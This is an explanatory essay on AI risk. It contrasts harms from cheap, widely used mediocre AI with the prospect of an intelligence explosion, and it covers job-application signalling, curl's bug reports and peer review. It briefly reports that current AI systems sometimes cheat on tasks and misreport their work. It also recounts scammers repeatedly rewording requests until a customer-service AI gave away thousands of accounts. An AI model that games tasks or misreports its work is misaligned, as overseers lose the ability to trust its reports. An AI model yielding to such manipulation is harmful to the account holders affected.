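# The dangers of average AI used everywhere, and whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion

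## Two accounts of where the danger of AI lies

Large language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from enormous collections of text and use them to produce new text, including answers to questions and code. Companies sell them as chatbots and, increasingly, as agents, which carry out a series of actions for a user with little supervision. Many people think this technology could do grave harm, but they disagree about how.

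In one account, AI becomes dangerous once it is good enough, cheap and in use everywhere, even if it never surpasses people. In the other, the danger comes from an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development until years of progress take months. Here, average (or mediocre) AI means AI whose work in a given use is unreliable or no better than an ordinary competent person's, whatever the best models can do elsewhere. Scale means how many people a system serves and how many tasks and copies it runs at once.

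### Mediocre AI with access to the world

Gary Marcus gave an early statement of the worry about ordinary AI systems in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023). Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who doubts that language models lead to human-level machines, objected that much of the literature equated the risk of AI with the risk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at all kinds of mental work. The language models of the time, including GPT-4, often stated falsehoods with confidence. Marcus argued that the damage this does depends on how many people use the software and what the software can access. Both were growing, and a company called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate practically any program or online service.

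Marcus then argued from history that the critical variable is power, not intelligence. People of no special intelligence have done enormous damage when they had power, and power often comes down to access, as in the extreme case of a fool who holds the nuclear codes.

The nuclear example shows only that great harm is possible without great intelligence, which few would deny. A more useful implication of the argument is that the damage from an unreliable system should depend more on the permissions people give it than on how silly its mistakes are. Two incidents fit this prediction. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci recalled in a June 2026 *New York Times* essay, quoted at length in *Dr. Zeynep Tufekci Clarifies A.I* (Simanaitis, 2026), that McDonald's gave up on an order-taking bot after videos of its blunders spread. In one case, it added hundreds of dollars of chicken nuggets to a customer's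 order. Meta, the owner of Instagram, let AI handle customer service, and scammers talked the system into giving them more than 20,000 accounts, including that of the Obama White House. Neither mistake was clever, but Meta's system could do more damage because it could transfer control of accounts, while the McDonald's bot could only fill in orders.

Marcus said in 2023 that rapid self-improvement was not "an immediate possibility", but did not conclude that people should ignore it. Marcus argued that current systems already posed risks for which nobody had prepared, that later ones might be harder to control, and that quarrelling over who had picked the wrong risk helped no one. Marcus's tone has since hardened. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that humanity might not survive another five years. Marcus replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is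 not going to kill all humans* (2026) that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies had made the real harms worse. Even then, the two disagreed mostly about timing. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes Marcus as finding Coxon's account of dangerous thinking inside the two companies plausible.

### Good enough, cheap and everywhere

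Tufekci, who teaches at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In a lecture at MIT in February 2025, she asked whether the real threat was "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence": models that may not equal a person but are cheap, widely available and easy to run in great numbers. According to The Tech's *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks* (2025), she compared society to Jenga, in which removing one block can bring down others. Some parts of society work only because certain tasks are difficult. A job application takes time to write, so an employer can infer that the applicant cares enough about the job to spend that time. Once software can write thousands of tailored letters, employers can no longer infer this, and they turn to software to screen the applications.

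Tufekci gave the general form of the argument that December at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Her abstract, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, argues that technology makes difficult things easy and scarce things abundant, which breaks arrangements that used the old difficulty as proof, filter or signal. Yin's notes on the lecture, *Invited talk*, list five proofs that Tufekci thinks people are losing: proof of effort, authenticity, accuracy, sincerity and humanity. Courts, for instance, need evidence that is hard to fake, and readers used to take a well-written, well-cited text as a rough sign that its writer knew the subject.

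A better filter may not replace the one that failed. Ingram's *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?* quotes a summary by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in which employers who can no longer trust cover letters rely instead on the prestige of an applicant's university or on personal connections. This would be worse for outsiders than relying on cover letters was.

Marcus and Tufekci describe different dangers, though the two are easy to conflate. Marcus worries about the harm mediocre AI does when it fails. In Tufekci's cover letter example, the harm arises even though the AI writes a perfectly good letter. A more reliable model would ease Marcus's worry but wouldn't help the employer, who would receive cover letters that are even more alike.

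Tufekci uses the printing press to show that people misjudge who will gain from a new technology. The Catholic Church expected it to produce more Latin bibles and more indulgences (remissions of punishment for sin, which the Church sold), but it also produced Martin Luther's pamphlets. This is a sound example of bad forecasting, but the link from the press to the religious wars that followed is much weaker. In her abstract, she claims that those wars killed proportionally more people than all later major wars and pandemics combined, and Yin's notes give a figure of about a third of the German population. A third of Germans is a far smaller share of Europeans, and the abstract names neither a territory nor a period, so the larger comparison is hard to test. The Thirty Years' War also began more than a century and a half after Gutenberg's press, and dynasties and princes pursued quarrels of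 their own in it. Cheap print helped the Reformation spread, but nobody can say what share of the deaths should be attributed to it.

Tufekci's car example has a different weakness. She argued at MIT that cars beat horses because they were much easier to get, not because they were faster. But cars eventually became faster too, and carried heavier loads farther, so the example cannot separate the effect of easier access from that of better performance. It does support a narrower point she made to a meeting of radiologists, which Klenske (2025) reports in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*. People could not foresee suburbs, pollution or the demand for oil by comparing one car with one horse, because those effects came from replacing 100,000 horses with 100,000 cars.

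Tufekci also picked both examples with hindsight, from among the technologies that did upend their societies. A fair sample would include the pocket calculator, which made a difficult skill easy and which schools absorbed after some resistance. She told the radiologists that people, herself included, predict badly. That caution also applies to her own forecast that once nobody can trust a video or a testimony, people may accept centralised surveillance in order to know what is real. The history is a reason to look for effects of scale, but estimating their size requires examining the mechanisms case by case.

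### Four ways that scale turns modest ability into harm

The simplest danger of average AI is volume. In a hypothetical example, a fraudster who writes 20 letters a day and fools one reader in a hundred finds a victim every five days. Software that sends 20,000 letters a day, each a hundred times less likely to fool its reader, finds two victims every day, ten times as many. Marcus quoted a similar warning from Europol, the European police agency, which expected language models to increase the speed and number of online frauds as well as their quality.

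Signals can lose their value without anyone having bad intentions or making an error. A costly signal proves ability or sincerity as long as people who lack that quality find it too hard to produce. When it becomes easier for everyone to produce, each letter or essay may improve while the reader learns less about the writer.

Checking can also become overloaded when things take less time to make than to judge. Brooks (2026) describes a tutor who sent parents a weekly progress report and received from one of them a 3,000-word reply with section headings, almost certainly written by ChatGPT. The reply took seconds to generate but minutes to read. A team that can check 120 reports a week can keep up with 100, but if AI triples the number to 300, 180 go unread every week. Unless the team can pick out the good reports beforehand, it misses three in five of them, even if the proportion of good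 reports hasn't changed.

Shared errors, or correlated errors, are mistakes that many users or copies make together because they rely on the same or similar models. They change how harm is distributed even when the average amount of harm stays the same. If 10,000 clinics each decide one case with a 1 per cent chance of error, the expected number of errors is 100. If the clinics err independently, the actual number will nearly always be between 70 and 130. If they all rely on one model that is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them errs and a 1 per cent chance that all 10,000 do. Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. Two independent reviewers who are each wrong once in 100 cases are both wrong only once in 10,000, whereas two copies of a model with the same error rate that always agree are both wrong once in 100.

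Better AI would not remove all four problems. It would reduce shared errors by making errors rarer. But it would probably make fraud worse, since fraudulent letters would convince more people, and it would eliminate whatever value cover letters still have.

### The intelligence explosion

AI systems already do part of the work of building AI systems. As they do more of it, faster and better, they amount to a larger research workforce, which can build better systems and so grow again. If this growth more than makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find, progress accelerates, and advances that would have taken years arrive within months or less. People might then face machines far more capable than themselves before learning to control them.

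The mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). The fullest recent account of the idea is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They particularly fear that dangerous capabilities would arrive faster than society could prepare for them, that people would lose oversight of systems built by other systems, and that whoever controlled the process could escape the usual checks on power. They also expect large benefits, such as medical cures arriving years early.

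Writers use several terms loosely, and some disputes disappear once those terms are distinguished. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps make better AI, which then helps more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that some version of this loop already operates. That does not settle whether an explosion will follow, because the loop can fade if each improvement helps less than the last.

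Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Speed is what separates the two: progress could sustain its own acceleration and still take decades to become dramatic. (Some economists reserve "explosion" for something stricter, a quantity that their equations send to infinity in a finite time.)

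A software-driven intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, without more compute, the hardware and processing that developers use to train, run and experiment with AI. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this version because a company can put an improved program to work almost at once, whereas new chips and chip factories take years to build. Whether progress accelerates depends largely on the returns to research effort, which economists write as r. This number compares the growth of research labour with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

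Marcus was right in 2023 that no intelligence explosion was at hand, but the same confidence would be harder to justify now. Three and a half years later, AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it. Even Chan and colleagues, who take an explosion seriously, say that the gains from automating research had not reached the level needed to trigger one, though newer systems were probably getting close.

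### Why both accounts can be true

Neither claim implies the other. If no AI model ever improved again, there would be no intelligence explosion, but companies would still go on installing existing models in banks, schools and government offices for years. The harms of average AI would spread with them, including fraud, worthless signals, long queues and shared errors.

An intelligence explosion could also happen without much harm from average AI. Institutions might adapt well. If employers go back to interviews and supervised tests, and banks stop trusting voices on the telephone, ordinary AI might be only a manageable nuisance. Meanwhile, AI systems inside one company might be improving their successors very quickly. Developers use their newest research systems internally before they sell them, so this could happen with hardly any public use of the models involved.

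Both dangers could occur, or neither could. Evidence that chatbots give away accounts therefore does not count against an intelligence explosion, and a measured speed-up in AI research does not show that cover letters still work.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the account of an intelligence explosion into three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and that these systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. One can accept the first claim and doubt that laboratories, factories and laws would change as fast as the third requires. Williams, a self-described sceptic, finds that the strongest objections concern the speed and scale of the change, not its direction.

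The main dispute is over which danger deserves more attention. In her title, Tufekci tells her audience that they are having the wrong nightmares, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* argues that stories of all-powerful machines overlook how much of the strangeness is already here. Attention is limited, but deciding where to direct it requires comparing the probability and stakes of each danger, and neither a list of present harms nor a model of future growth provides that comparison. In 2023 Marcus thought the ranking was a distraction, since doctors treat sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer.

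The two accounts are logically independent, but the dangers they describe could still be causally linked. A public that can no longer tell real evidence from fake would struggle to judge whether a company had lost control of its research. The closest link is through AI research itself. If developers can run very large numbers of average AI researchers, together these might set off an intelligence explosion without any single brilliant system. Chan and colleagues leave this open, remarking that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

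### What "average" means in December 2026

It may seem odd to speak of average AI when a model has helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's model, and released it on 20 November 2026. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof the day after its release, although hardly anyone can read it.

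Yet only months earlier, the scammers had persuaded Meta's customer service to hand over those Instagram accounts. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6, one of the strongest models of the year, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can complete in hours or days. They also report that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misreport their work. Researchers call this mix of strengths and weaknesses "jagged", the word used in the title of The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.

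The setting explains part of the gap. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing and lists what supported it: months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, a program that rejects any false step, and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics built up over years. A customer-service system has none of these. Nor was anybody trying to trick Claude into a false proof, while the scammers could keep rewording their requests to the customer-service system until one worked.

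Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, drew the opposite lesson from the same proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that the methods should extend to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. The two sides are closer here than they sound, since Marcus credits the success to checkability, and Tufekci's essay of June 2026 exempts coding from her doubts because a computer can test the result. That exemption covers a good part of the work an intelligence explosion would depend on, but not all of it, because the real test of a new training method may be a training run that lasts three months or more.

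Whether a model is "average" therefore depends on how it is used. The same model can do brilliant work when a specialist guides it and a computer checks every line, but mediocre work at a help desk where the only person reading its answer is trying to deceive it.

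## Job applications after AI made good writing cheap

The cover letter, Tufekci's example, is also one of the best-studied cases of a costly signal losing its value. The economist Michael Spence explained how such signals work in 1973. Later economists applied his theory mostly to education, but it fits cover letters just as well.

### Spence's model in numbers

Suppose half the applicants for a type of job are able and would produce work worth $300, while the other half would produce work worth $100. Employers can't tell the two groups apart, and because they compete for workers, they pay what they expect the work to be worth. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes an able applicant $50 worth of time, because they quickly see what the job requires, and takes a less able applicant $250 worth.

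If employers treat a tailored letter as proof of ability, writing one raises an applicant's pay from $100 to $300. Writing the letter costs an able applicant $50 and a less able applicant $250, so only able applicants gain enough from the $200 raise to write one. Employers then find that everyone who sent a tailored letter is able, so they keep trusting the letters. This would hold even if the letters contained nothing useful.

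Employers can learn something from a letter because it costs the two types of applicant different amounts. If it cost everyone $50, everyone would write one, and if it cost everyone $250, nobody would, so employers would learn nothing in either case.

Suppose software cuts the cost of a tailored letter to $1 for everyone. All the applicants send one, and employers find that the work is worth $200 on average and lower the pay to that amount. After the cost of the letter, every applicant keeps $199, whereas able applicants used to keep $250 and less able ones $100. Nobody can safely stop writing letters, because employers would take a missing one as a bad sign. In a column for Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Judd Kessler says the tailored letter has gone from a differentiator to a prerequisite.

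Employers still hire everyone in this example, so total output hasn't fallen, and able applicants save some time. The loss comes when an employer has to choose between applicants. With one job and one applicant of each type, an employer who can trust letters gets $300 of work every time, while one who has to guess gets $200 on average.

### Freelancer.com before and after the one-click tool

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this pattern on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs that were posted between January 2021 and July 2024, had budgets of $30 to $250, and drew 2.7 million applications.

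To measure tailoring, a language model graded proposals on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the job details and understood the job's goal, and these counted double. The other four covered skills, experience, grammar and tone. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. The site's click records also showed how long each worker took to apply after opening the job post.

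Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, proposals worked much as Spence's model predicts. Workers who spent longer on a proposal produced a more tailored one and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers were willing to pay for tailoring. Among the proposals they probably looked at, one that was a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) more tailored had the same chance of winning as a rival priced $25.67 lower.

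In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some of its paying members a button that wrote a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers could not see who had used it. Proposals written with the button averaged 11.9 on an 18-point scale of tailoring to the job, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. By the spring and summer of 2024, employers valued one standard deviation of tailoring at $14.85, while the value of one standard deviation of reputation on the site had risen from $27.96 to $46.24. Tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would do the job well.

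The software did not have to be brilliant to cause this, because it only had to replace a brief, ordinary effort. Workers had spent an average of about 90 seconds on an application, including the time to read the job post. Proposals' scores varied more in 2024 than before ChatGPT, but employers could no longer infer much from the differences.

### Who gets the job instead

Comparing hiring before and after ChatGPT cannot isolate the effect of easier writing. ChatGPT may also have changed which coding jobs people outsource, and the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, which would make it harder for employers to read each one carefully. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a structural model, a set of equations for how workers choose their prices and effort and how employers choose whom to hire. They estimated the model from data collected before ChatGPT, then removed the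 written signal, held everything else fixed and calculated whom employers would hire.

In this simulated market, employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These changes were not observed on Freelancer.com. Ability is also an estimate, modelled from the prices workers asked and the time they spent on proposals. The shift is large partly because abler workers tended to have higher costs and so could not win jobs by underbidding. Employers also had few other ways to judge ability, since reputation, country and speed of reply accounted for only about 3 per cent of its variation.

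The simulation probably overstates the damage, because it treats proposals as worthless evidence and gives employers no new way to screen applicants. Employers in 2024 still put some value on tailoring. The average winning price falls by about 5 per cent in the simulation, close to the actual fall on the site, from $113 to $108. But the lowest bidder's share of awarded jobs fell from 24 per cent to 16 per cent, which would be odd if employers were simply choosing on price instead. The larger number of bidders per job and the growing value of reputation may each explain part of this.

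Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found some evidence of a shift towards price on Upwork, another freelancing site. After ChatGPT's release, price mattered more to clients in the job categories most exposed to AI, and the information in workers' profiles mattered less. Weaker signals could explain this, but clients might instead care less about a freelancer's skill because AI now does more of the work.

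*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same button on Freelancer.com, using data on 5.5 million applications from January to September 2023. It measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between the application and the job post. After the button arrived, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from an employer) fell by 51 per cent, and the correlation with job offers by 79 per cent. The release of GPT-4 a month before the button may account for some of both declines.

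Workers used the button for only about 17 per cent of applications, but a minority can spoil the signal for everyone when employers cannot tell who used the tool. In Cui and colleagues' version of the signalling model, an employer marks down each letter by the boost the tool gives, multiplied by the probability that the writer used it, which is higher for better letters. Able workers without the tool therefore suffer most, because employers suspect them of using it.

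Using the button initially raised applicants' chance of a callback by about 3.6 percentage points, from an average of 7 per cent, although the estimate is imprecise and the effect faded after two months. Weak writers improved their letters most. Yet Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rates of interviewing, hiring or finishing jobs. Similarly, in Galdin and Silbert's data, the completion rate after ChatGPT's release was 99 per cent of its earlier level. There is therefore little direct evidence that employers ended up with worse workers, perhaps because AI also helped weaker freelancers do the work.

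Both studies come from one website, which is unusual because it limits how many applications a worker can send. *Signaling in the Age of AI* warns in its conclusion that without such a limit, AI could overwhelm employers with applications and affect hiring differently.

### Letters to ordinary employers

In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, economists at Tilburg University, had 137 students write longer application letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from those firms, who did not know who had used it, rated that group's letters 0.22 standard deviations higher, a modest gain that was only just statistically significant. The weakest letters improved most.

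However, the recruiters were not detectably more willing to interview these students. ChatGPT had improved the openings and closings of the letters, but the recruiters cared most about clear writing and the applicant's motivation. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect on interviews, and the students used GPT-3.5, which newer models have surpassed. A better model might well write a convincing paragraph about motivation, which would help the applicant but make the letter even less useful to the recruiter for judging applicants.

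The same team then asked 401 recruiters to judge five letters each. Those who tried to pick out the letters written with ChatGPT were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Another group learned which letters had involved ChatGPT. They did not mark those letters down, but they gave more credit to strong letters written without it and were more willing to interview the writers. Recruiters could recover some of the old signal if they had a reliable way to know who wrote a letter. Asking applicants to declare their use of AI wouldn't be reliable, because those who lied would benefit and recruiters could not catch them.

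### When AI makes a signal clearer

Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that AI can make applicants harder or easier to tell apart, depending on whether novices or experts gain more from it. Suppose an expert's pitch scores 8 points and a novice's scores 5. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's pitch and 3 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1, and a reader will often confuse the two. If AI adds 3 points for the expert and 1 for the novice, the gap grows to 5. Some people also get more out of AI for reasons unrelated to their expertise. This adds noise, so applicants become easier to tell apart only if experts gain enough more than novices to outweigh it.

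In their 2023 experiments, 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. They wrote each pitch first without ChatGPT and then with it. About 800 people with hiring or investing experience, who knew which pitches ChatGPT might have helped with, estimated how likely each writer was to have real experience in the field. Writers' access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 per cent on average, and their interest in costlier evidence, such as background checks, by 6 to 9 per cent.

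However, judgements of writers from non-English-speaking countries became more accurate. Cowgill and co-authors suggest that experts in this group knew the English vocabulary of their field and could use it to steer ChatGPT, while novices with weak English could not.

The percentages deserve little weight because the participants were earning about $12 an hour in an online study, not applying for real jobs. Benzell and Fradkin pressed Cowgill on this in a podcast episode about the research, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* Fradkin would treat the result only as a proof of concept, though it does show that the signal doesn't have to get weaker.

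It also suggests how to design a better test. Cowgill argued on the podcast that AI makes many tests less informative because too many people can score near the maximum. An open-ended task, such as analysing a difficult dataset at home, leaves room for experts to do better than others. But it will separate applicants only as long as an expert with AI does noticeably better than a novice with the same AI, and each stronger model may narrow that gap.

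### What employers can use instead

A supervised test or a live conversation is again harder for weaker applicants than for able ones, because they cannot hand it over to software. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin recommends such screening mainly for more valuable jobs. On Freelancer.com, employers receive about 60 applications within minutes. Interviewing every applicant for 20 minutes would take 20 hours, for a job that pays around $110. Employers can therefore interview only a shortlist, and able people who are left off it never get to show what they can do. In-person interviews also favour those who live nearby or can afford to travel.

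Galdin also suggests paying someone for the first 10 per cent of a job before offering the rest. This comes closest to measuring what the employer wants, and it doesn't matter if the worker uses AI, since the same worker would use it for the remaining 90 per cent. Trials suit freelance work that can be done in stages, such as building a website, but are much less suitable for salaried posts, because few people with rent to pay can give up a steady job for a two-week trial.

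Employers on Freelancer.com have already begun to rely more on track records, which makes it harder for newcomers to get the first job they need to earn reviews. Of the workers who applied for the coding jobs in Galdin and Silbert's study after ChatGPT's release, 84 per cent had never won a job on the site.

Recommendations can help some of them, though not those who have never had a job and so have no supervisor to ask. Kessler and Sara Heller gave randomly chosen young people a letter from the supervisor of their summer job, which raised their employment by 4.5 per cent over the next year and their earnings by 4.9 per cent over four years. It doesn't matter if the supervisor wrote the letter with AI, because its value comes from a real person being willing to vouch for the applicant.

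Prestige, the replacement Hullman fears, is the easiest to use, since an employer can sort thousands of applicants by university in seconds. None of these studies measured whether employers are doing so. If they are, able people from little-known universities lose out, and employers may have little reason to protect them. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, employers are slightly better off because lower pay makes up for hiring less able workers, while workers as a group lose about 4 per cent of what they gained from the market.

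## Bug reports and scientific papers that outrun the people who check them

An employer who can't learn anything from cover letters can still hire somebody, but people who maintain widely used software can't safely ignore a stranger's report of a security flaw. If the report is true, ignoring it leaves their users exposed. With AI, it takes almost no effort to write a report that looks worth checking, but checking it still takes hours of skilled work.

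### The price of one real find

Suppose a project receives 10 bug reports a week, 5 of which describe real flaws, and each report takes 3 hours to check. The team spends 30 hours a week checking reports, or 6 hours per real flaw. Then AI tools spread, and the project receives 100 reports a week, 8 of which describe real flaws. Checking them all takes 300 hours, or 37.5 hours per real flaw.

If the team still has only 30 hours, it can check 10 of the 100 reports. If it picks them at random, it will find 0.8 real flaws a week on average instead of 5, and so fix fewer, even though outsiders are reporting more real flaws than before.

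The checking time per real flaw is the time per check divided by the share of reports that are real. The number of reports doesn't affect this figure, but it does determine the total hours. If AI improves until 50 of the 100 reports are real, the checking time per real flaw drops back to 6 hours, but the team still needs 300 hours a week for checking, and it has 50 flaws to fix instead of 5. The maintainers of a program called curl have experienced something like both situations.

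### The end of curl's bug bounty

Curl is free software for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has thirty billion installations, on devices from phones to cars. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, paying outsiders who reported security flaws through a company called HackerOne. According to Stenberg's post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the scheme uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. In the scheme's earlier years, the team confirmed over 15 per cent of the reports it received.

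In 2025 that share fell below 5 per cent. Stenberg reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that curl's security team received about two reports in an average week, and that each took three or four of its seven members between half an hour and three hours apiece. At those rates, finding one confirmed flaw had once taken the team at most 10 to 80 person-hours of checking, and now took at least 30 to 240. Stenberg worked on curl full time, but some of the others might have had only three hours a week for it.

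It is less clear how much of this AI caused. Only about a fifth of the 2025 reports were obvious "AI slop", and removing them would have raised the valid share from 5 per cent to just over 6. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, and that they hid it better. But the valid share may also have been low because earlier researchers had already found most of the easy flaws. HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise in reports at other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails. Curl's experience in 2025 is good evidence that false reports can exhaust a small team, but weaker evidence that AI was causing this problem for software projects in general.

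The team stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to submit bugs that a chatbot had invented.

### When the reports became accurate

The false reports had almost disappeared by the spring, but the total number of reports kept growing. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* described a typical week that April, in which the team received seven reports and confirmed one. Reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate. Most came from people using AI, and many that revealed no vulnerability still pointed to an ordinary bug or unclear documentation. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15 or 16 per cent. By mid-November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years.

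At least one was serious. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's scanner to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. An attack would have needed an unlikely set of conditions, but Stenberg called the flaw one of the worst in curl in a long time, and the team brought its next release forward by two weeks.

An accurate report also takes more work to handle than a false one, because someone has to write a fix, work out which versions contain the flaw and publish a warning to users. By the summer the maintainers were so tired that they refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, which Stenberg (2026) judged possibly their best decision in a long while. They knew of no attack that resulted, though they couldn't rule one out. In October they began handling all but the most serious reports in public,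 so that strangers could help. This gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before users install the fix, but Stenberg accepted that risk because the team was close to its limit.

On 5 November, Anthropic's scanner sent the team 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg and the other maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. So 41 of the 45 reports described real problems, but most of these were less serious than reported. Many AI-generated reports now involve odd combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use.

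Curl's experience shows that volume can overwhelm checkers even when most of the reports they receive are accurate. Stenberg considers this much harder to deal with than the earlier slop. But because the reports are better, the team's checking made curl safer in 2026, whereas most of it produced nothing in 2025. That added safety matters more because attackers can search for the same flaws with the same tools. Quality is still something of a problem, since the maintainers now spend less time finding out whether a report is true but more time deciding whether it matters, which takes at least as much skill.

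### Papers and the people who review them

Scientific journals and conferences rely on peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper, usually without pay. Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, rely on moderators to keep out unsuitable ones. Reviewers and moderators now have more papers to read.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, using software to flag abstracts whose words resembled a language model's. After their first flagged paper, authors' output rose compared with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers. The rise was 36 per cent on arXiv (the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science), 53 per cent on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 per cent on SSRN (social sciences).

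These increases may be overstated. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, describes a criticism by Renault and co-authors that the software tends to date an author's adoption of AI to an unusually productive month, because four papers posted in one month give it four chances to flag AI use. The same method finds a rise even with made-up adoption dates. Contaldi's own count also suggests a smaller effect. Outside computer science, submissions to arXiv grew by about 8 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, in line with the long-term trend.

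Kusumegi and colleagues' other main finding doesn't depend on when an author adopted AI. Among papers with no sign of AI use, those written in more complex prose were more likely to have been published in a journal or at a conference by June 2024, but among papers flagged for AI use, the more complex ones were less likely to have been. Publication within 18 months is a crude test of quality, since good papers often take longer, but reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Like tailored cover letters, polished prose had stopped being a useful sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead judge papers by their authors' reputations and universities. This could hurt researchers who are not native English speakers, who seem to have gained the most from AI's help with writing.

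A much clearer rise in volume began around the end of 2025, soon after companies released agents that could handle long tasks. Since December 2025, submissions to arXiv outside computer science have run 17 per cent above their trend. Mathematics submissions more than doubled, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. Contaldi attributes the rise to AI partly because submissions rose most in fields where people can do all their work at a desk. For instance, growth sped up in theoretical particle physics but slowed in experimental particle physics.

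The timing and pattern make this explanation plausible, but submission counts can't show which papers involved AI or how good they are. For Contaldi's own paper, Claude retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi estimates that the same work would normally have taken at least a week. The time a careful referee needs has not fallen comparably, unless the referee also hands the work to AI, as many already do. An estimated 21 per cent of the reviews submitted to one major machine learning conference in late 2025 were entirely machine-written.

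### A company that doubled its output

Checking seems to have gone better at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told its developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of them. The average number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

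The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if the extra code had been much worse, because developers would have had to undo more of it. But the number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 per cent to 68 per cent, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 per cent to 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99.

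Even when people reviewed the code, they more often approved it without commenting. He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain or flaws that nobody has noticed. Developers also submitted many more bug fixes, but the data cannot show whether these repaired old code or the new AI-written code.

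The company had advantages that curl's security team lacks. It knew everyone who submitted code and could hold them responsible, and it could pay for automated reviewers. Much of a code change is also easy to test. Curl has had little trouble with bad pull requests because about 200 automatic checks run on each one before a maintainer needs to look at it. No similar set of checks can determine whether a reported security flaw is real and important.

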